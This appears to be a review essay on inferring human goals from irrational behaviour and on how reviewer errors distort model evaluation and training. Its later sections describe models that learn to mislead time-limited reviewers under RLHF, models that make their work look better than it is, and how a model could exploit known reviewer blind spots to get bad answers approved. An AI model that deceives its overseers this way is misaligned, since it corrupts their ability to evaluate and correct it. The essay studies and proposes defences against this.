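Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem remains even with unlimited data. Write R for a person's goals and p for the planner, meaning whatever process turns goals into actions. The person's behavior is then

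π = p(R).

An observer sees only a person's behavior, π, and not the goals or the planner that turns goals into behavior. Any goals are compatible with π, because some planner would produce π from them. For example, a planner could ignore the goals and always output π. More observations can't narrow down the goals, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

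Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the person's goals and the planner that turns those goals into actions. They show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that the person has no goals and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, mistakes included. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and these contain little else.

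Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior also has an opposite that fits equally well. A user who wants to keep files and rarely slips behaves exactly like one who wants to lose them and nearly always fails. Reversing both the goals and the planner makes the program barely longer, so a system can't tell which explanation is right by picking the simpler one.

The proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as reasonable behavior. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

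### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a system must assume about human biases. It simulated people moving around a grid to collect rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and some also chose partly at random.

A neural network learned how the demonstrators turned goals into actions. The method assumed that they planned the same way in similar tasks. One version also learned from 7,000 tasks in which the goals were known. Another started with an optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrators' behavior. The table shows how much of the possible reward a system would earn by pursuing the goals it inferred.

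| Approach | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume optimal behavior | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the bias, with goals known for most tasks | 90% |
| Learn the bias, starting from optimal behavior | 86% |
| Learn the bias, with neither kind of help | 3% |

The version in the last row inferred goals that were almost useless, but it predicted actions best. When the simulated people acted optimally, it predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the next best version. This is what we would expect from the impossibility result, and it means a developer can't use prediction scores to check whether a system has inferred people's goals correctly.

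The learned planners were also imprecise. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned ones earned about 87%. But the exact planner earned only 9% when the demonstrators' choices included random noise. The demonstrators were all simulated, so the researchers knew their true goals, which is rarely possible with real people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

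### Mistakes can reveal preferences

Human error can also make goals easier to infer. Perfectly rational people with different goals often act alike. For example, they would keep a file whether it was worth $1 or $1,000 to them. But if people mistakenly delete files less often when the files matter more to them, their error rate is some evidence of how much they care.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed this with simulated drivers who had one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so watching them removed less than 1% of an observer's uncertainty about those preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed half of the uncertainty.

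Inferring what people want from irrational behavior requires a good model of their bias. A short-sighted person may go for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the large one. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, such errors could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behavior. Identifying the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann assumption. But Chan and colleagues say the observer still needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

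Novices are harder still to learn from because they change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of learner, illustrated here by a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the viewer's choices approach the best possible on average, it can reliably infer only which genre the viewer likes best. If the viewer keeps choosing according to the Boltzmann model while learning, the observer can also estimate how much the viewer likes each of the other genres. That estimate requires knowing β, so it again depends on an assumption about how people err.

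### What broad data can add

Broad data can show how often people take each action, how this varies with skill, and what they do next. In the delete example, a log might show how many users restore the file right afterward. With the 10% slip rate, 90 of every 185 deletions are mistakes. If everyone who deletes a file by mistake notices and restores it, the log shows the true rate. If only half notice, the log shows 45 restorations, and the system will estimate the chance of a mistake at 24%. A filter that keeps only completed deletions would remove even this evidence.

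Treating a restoration as evidence of a mistake is an assumption, because the user may have changed their mind. Spoken reasons help distinguish the two, though people don't voice every change in their understanding. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud in 144 attempts at unfamiliar games and found 15 cases where someone settled on a false belief about the rules. In 11 of those cases, the person later corrected the belief. Without the recordings, an observer might have mistaken some of the resulting moves for preferences or random slips.

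Records of tasks with a known aim, like the known goals in Shah and colleagues' experiment, let a developer study how people fall short of a goal. Most chess players want to win, for example, and students usually want their programs to run. The developer still has to assume that people make similar errors when their goals are unknown.

Some evidence suggests that human errors have a structure a model could learn. In one dataset in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), 82 people made choices that broke the rules of rational choice. At least one model of shortlisting or limited attention perfectly fitted the choices of 77 of them. Flexible models can also fit some random choices, so a perfect fit doesn't prove that people chose this way.

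### Do language models expect people to make mistakes?

A language model could supply the missing account of human error, since its training text describes many human choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using nearly 10,000 problems in which people had chosen between gambles. The rational choice was the gamble with the highest expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability.

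People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people chose. Without reasoning, its predictions were less rational, but their correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the human choices.

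They also gave the models 47 choices between sets of candies and asked how strongly each choice showed a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. But people also tend to interpret others' choices as if they were rational, so an assistant can read behavior as a human observer would and still be wrong about the person. This is also a reason for caution about using human judges to test a method, as Evans and colleagues did.

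Liu and colleagues suggest that the models expect people to be more rational than they are because editors remove mistakes from published text. They didn't test this, and post-training may also contribute.

Tests on some newer models found the same tendency. The Daily Star reports on a study in which models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a guessing game under the conditions of 16 earlier experiments with people. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33. If everyone reasons that far, the best guess is about 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero. According to ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds*, the models adjusted their guesses to the opponents described but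 often still guessed too close to zero.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found a related problem in GPT-5, which struggled to reproduce people's estimates of a game's likely outcome when those estimates fell short of the optimal analysis. These tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

Models' own choices are distinct from their predictions of people's choices, but they suggest a possible cause. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models chose almost rationally, while conversational ones were slightly more like people. Comparisons between related open models pointed to training in mathematical reasoning as a key factor, although such training can change the objective as well as the data. Models can also make human-like choices through a different process than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer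 and Belinkov, 2026), describing a purchase as a treat made all 12 models choose premium products more often, as it does with people. But most of the time the models didn't shift their attention from price to quality as a theory of human choice predicts.

Robotics researchers already use language models for this kind of inference. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helps a person build a structure without knowing the person's target. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, and the robot compares the predictions with the person's actions. If the language model predicts too few mistakes, the robot could treat one misplaced piece as strong evidence for the wrong target.

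When a person's behavior doesn't make clear what they want, a system can find out by asking them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) has a language model ask questions to find goals that a person's stated plan doesn't reveal. Another language model plays the person, so the method still needs testing with people who misunderstand the questions or don't know exactly what they want.

### Working with imperfect partners

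Misjudging human error is especially harmful in cooperation. An opponent's unexpected mistake helps the AI in a competitive game, but a partner's unexpected mistake in a cooperative game hurts them both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the competitive game, the AI scores 7 points instead of the predicted 3 because its opponent errs, while in the cooperative game it scores 1 instead of the predicted 8 because its partner errs.

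"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Some AI partners trained only with other AI players. Another trained by reinforcement learning alongside a model of human players, which was behavior-cloned from about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout.

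Sixty people then each played with one type of partner in five kitchens. The partner trained with the human model scored higher than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, partners trained with copies of themselves had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they moved in only one direction around a ring and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

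In simulation, an AI that copied human play usually did better than AIs trained only with other AI players, but worse than one that had learned to work with a model of human play. The human data were therefore more useful for predicting the AI's human partner than for deciding how the AI should play.

The data didn't cover the full range of play, because Carroll and colleagues removed games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. The human model was also poor in the two kitchens where its partner had no clear advantage, and they think this weakness probably explains those results.

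Later work shows that an AI partner must also allow for unusual preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup even though onion soup earns more. A partner trained with a pool of skilled players ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The researchers argue that the training pool should include players with such preferences, even if those players earn less.

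Training with varied partners may provide some of the same benefit as training with realistic ones. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an AI trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four AI partners to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner, though that advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

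## What does oversight by fallible people require of the training data?

People also make mistakes when they judge a model's work. Developers use ratings, reviews and labels to measure how well a model performs and to decide which answers to reward in training. If reviewers approve bad answers, the measurement is wrong and training rewards some of the model's mistakes.

### What an approval rate implies

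Suppose reviewers wrongly approve a share a of bad answers and wrongly reject a share b of good ones. If the model's true success rate is p, the share of answers they approve is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

In this invented example, two groups of reviewers each approve 70% of a model's answers and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones.

| Reviewers | Bad answers wrongly approved | True success rate | Bad answers among those approved | Margin of error |
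|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful experts | 5% | 72% | 2% | ±4 points |
| Hurried reviewers | 40% | 55% | 26% | ±9 points |

A developer who trained on the hurried reviewers' approvals would reward a bad answer about a quarter of the time. The correction gives only the overall success rate, so it can't show which approved answers are bad.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978, to language models that judge other models' answers. It treats human labels as the truth. The margins in the table come from the paper's variance formula, assuming a very large number of ratings and error rates estimated from 100 bad and 100 good answers. The paper also shows that the raw approval rate is too high whenever the true success rate is below a/(a + b), which is 89% for the hurried reviewers.

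The correction becomes unreliable when reviewers can barely tell good answers from bad. If they approve 65% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, 1 − a − b is only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate moves the estimate by 20 points. The correction also fails if reviewers find nothing wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a company's transaction agents and reported no failures in one batch. When the judge approves every answer (q = 100%) and b, the share of good answers rejected, is zero, the formula gives a success rate of 100% whatever a is, so only an independent check can reveal the failures.

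A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, 1 − a − b was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the corrected comparison favor the wrong model with high confidence.

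The same problem can arise when a developer retrains a model. Suppose the hurried reviewers approve 10% of answers with arithmetic errors and 70% of those with invented citations. If the two errors are equally common, a, the share of wrong answers the reviewers approve, is 40%. If training removes most of the arithmetic errors but adds invented citations until they make up 90% of errors, a rises to 64%. Approval would then rise from 70% to 81% even if the true success rate stayed at 55%, and a developer who kept using the old value of a would estimate a success rate of 74%.

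In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a reward designed to reflect human judgments. Time-limited reviewers then wrongly approved more bad answers, although the model's answers were correct hardly more often than before. Developers therefore need to remeasure reviewers' error rates as the model changes.

### Expert labels and typical reviewers' labels

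To measure a and b, a developer needs careful experts and typical reviewers to judge the same answers. The experts decide which answers are correct, and comparing the reviewers' judgments with theirs shows what ordinary review would miss. The reviewers have to work with their usual time limits and tools, because extra time or better tools would make their error rates look too low.

Even a group of annotators with varied backgrounds can miss many errors. In Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), AI researchers, students training for medical professions and medical professionals looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The group often missed errors that later reviewers confirmed, even though the AI researchers and students had to consult at least one source.

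Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of judgments, mostly because neither saw an error, so their agreement hid how much they missed. Cecil and Freedman then sent new reviewers 834 suspect passages, along with the errors that the annotators or GPT-5 had suspected. In 70% of the comparisons with medical experts, the first annotator had accepted a passage that the expert judged wrong. The reverse happened in only 3%. These shares apply to suspect passages, not to chatbot answers in general.

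The second round didn't settle every case. Two medical experts reviewing the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The "truth" in the approval-rate formula therefore contains errors too. GPT-5 suggested 389 passages that no annotator had marked, but it also missed errors that people caught, so it was more useful as an extra reviewer than as a replacement.

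Untrained raters can be too generous as well as inattentive. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rated messages more favorably than experts did. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave uniformly favorable ratings to medical answers from three chatbots. For one chatbot, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

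If the developer wants to know whether patients will understand a medical answer, laypeople's ratings are the right data, because physicians can only guess what patients will find confusing. A layperson can find an accurate answer confusing without being wrong about medicine. Expert labels are the better standard for whether the answer is true.

Disagreement among ordinary reviewers can also help a developer decide where to use experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers agreed less with human coders than language models did. But the crowd workers disagreed more with one another on texts that had divided the coders, so their disagreement helped identify ambiguous texts. Disagreement wouldn't reveal an error that every reviewer misses.

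### Inserted errors and natural errors

Developers also train critics, models that point out errors to reviewers. Critics need examples of mistakes, and the quickest way to get them is to insert errors into good answers.

OpenAI did this for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. Both the trained critic and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds, so the artificial examples helped with natural errors too.

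But a reviewer had already noticed the natural bugs in this test, so it left out the bugs that reviewers usually miss, where a critic is most needed. A separate experiment came closer to testing those. The critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a second person who reviewed the answer with the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much in 6% of cases. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. The critics also invented more bugs than people did, which could mislead a reviewer who trusted them.

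*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on the two kinds of error. The researchers trained a small critic to notice when a model misquoted or left out values from a table. One version learned from a model's real mistakes, as labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another from errors inserted by simple rules. They tested both on real mistakes. Training on real mistakes raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, from 69.5% to 78.2%. Training on inserted errors helped when the test used the same model or the same set of tables as the training, but it made the critic worse on financial tables and on answers from Llama 4 Scout, a different kind of model.

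*HalluPeer* (2026) found better transfer. A detector trained only on errors inserted into scientific peer reviews caught all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its warnings were correct. The detector could still narrow down what a person has to read, but its warnings couldn't serve as labels.

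Inserting errors into training data may not teach the intended skill, even when the errors closely match a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that its inserted errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made in multiplication, yet training on them didn't teach models to correct themselves.

Tests with inserted errors may be more useful for ranking models than for predicting how well they will do on natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on finding the causes of faults in data systems. They found 43%, 19% and 11% of the inserted causes, and 70%, 45% and 10% of the natural ones. The models ranked in the same order on both, but three models and ten natural incidents are weak evidence.

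### Modeling what reviewers believe

Reviewers sometimes approve bad work because they misunderstand what happened. In an early experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating the rating as a judgment of what the reviewer believed had happened, so that the approval counts in favor of grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

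The underlying mathematics comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), who assume that reviewers choose between runs with Boltzmann rationality, based on what they believe. Let o be what the reviewer sees, B(s|o) the probability the reviewer gives to the course of events s, and G(s) its true value to the reviewer. The reviewer then values the run at

Σ B(s|o) G(s),

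where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. Ordinary training on these ratings favors whatever looks best to the reviewer. Lang and colleagues prove that, if this leads to worse results than the best possible policy, the model must be making its work look better than it is, paying a cost to make a good impression, or both.

If the developer knows B, it is sometimes possible to work backward to G. Suppose a front view makes the reviewer 80% sure that the hand grasped the ball, and the reviewer gives a score of 0.8. Writing g for the value of a grasp and m for the value of a miss,

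0.8g + 0.2m = 0.8.

Many pairs of values fit this equation, including g = 1 and m = 0, but also g = 0.8 and m = 0.8. A side view that makes the reviewer only 10% sure, and earns a score of 0.1, adds a second equation:

0.1g + 0.9m = 0.1.

Now only g = 1 and m = 0 fit. The developer needs examples that lead reviewers to different beliefs, and more ratings of the front view wouldn't help. Lang and colleagues show that in some realistic cases the ambiguity remains even when the developer knows exactly what reviewers believe.

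People don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. In their proposal, reviewers can misjudge many cases as long as each kind of problem is sometimes visible to them. If no reviewer ever notices a certain flaw, the dataset contains no information about how much reviewers would mind it.

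They propose using a capable model's internal activity to represent what happened, and an adapted version of the model to represent what the reviewer believes. The adapted version could be the same model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, a fine-tuned copy, or an earlier copy from partway through training that might have similar blind spots. Nobody has tested the proposal in their paper, and there are reasons to doubt that a prompt would be enough. GPT-4o predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, and models without a memory limit predicted that readers would remember nearly everything. Records of what real reviewers thought had happened, collected with their ratings, would let developers check how well the adapted version represents reviewers' beliefs.

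### When a strong model learns from weak labels

A model can sometimes learn the right answers from labels that contain many errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker model, which stood in for a fallible human supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and its GPT-2-level supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

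The strong model, or student, can outperform its teacher if it learns the pattern behind the labels but not the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which this happens because the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Other theories rely on a student with more capacity than its teacher, on stronger penalties for complex solutions, or on stopping training before the student learns the errors.

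*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's gain over its teacher to how far their predictions differ. The student is more likely to improve on its teacher when it learns the average of what similar teachers would predict, because averaging removes individual quirks. Suppose an essay deserves 10 points, and teachers give it 8 or 12 equally often. Their average squared error is 4, while a student that learns the average mark of 10 has no error. If the teachers are all too generous and give 12 or 14 equally often, their average squared error is 10. The student learns to give 13 and still has a squared error of 9, because averaging doesn't remove the generosity the teachers share. In both cases, the student's gain equals its average squared difference from the teachers' marks.

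The gain can be large under the right conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a simple neural network in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to about a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

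A less accurate supervisor can be the better one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits. Suppose one reviewer mislabels a random 20% of answers, while another mislabels only 10% but always approves answers with invented citations. The first reviewer's most common label is right for every type of answer. With enough data, a student of that reviewer can therefore learn to judge nearly every answer correctly, but a student of the second can learn to approve invented citations.

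Human reviewers' errors probably include many of the second kind, since reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle problems. Experiments in which models learn from weaker models may therefore overstate how well models learn from people. Developers could compare expert and typical labels on the same answers to find which errors are systematic, then use more of the expert labels on those.

### Could a model exploit what it knows about reviewers?

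A model that can predict which errors reviewers miss could help a developer find those errors. A serious objection to collecting data on reviewers' mistakes is that, if training rewards approval, the model could also use those predictions to get bad answers approved.

One reply is to keep the model of reviewers separate from the model being trained, and to keep records of reviewers' mistakes out of the latter's training data. Lang and Forré's proposal has this separation, although they don't present it as an answer to the objection. The protection is limited, because a language model may already have learned a lot about human error from ordinary text, and the reward itself carries information about what reviewers approve. In the study by Wen and colleagues, wrong approvals rose even without a special dataset of reviewers' blind spots.

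Another reply is to change what training rewards. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for true correctness misled reviewers far less often than models trained on the imperfect reward. Checking every answer that carefully takes a lot of work, but a separate model that predicts reviewers' judgments could pick out the answers that typical reviewers are most likely to approve wrongly, so that experts can check those. Its predictions of approval should not be used as the reward, because the model being trained would then learn to exploit the reviewers' mistakes.
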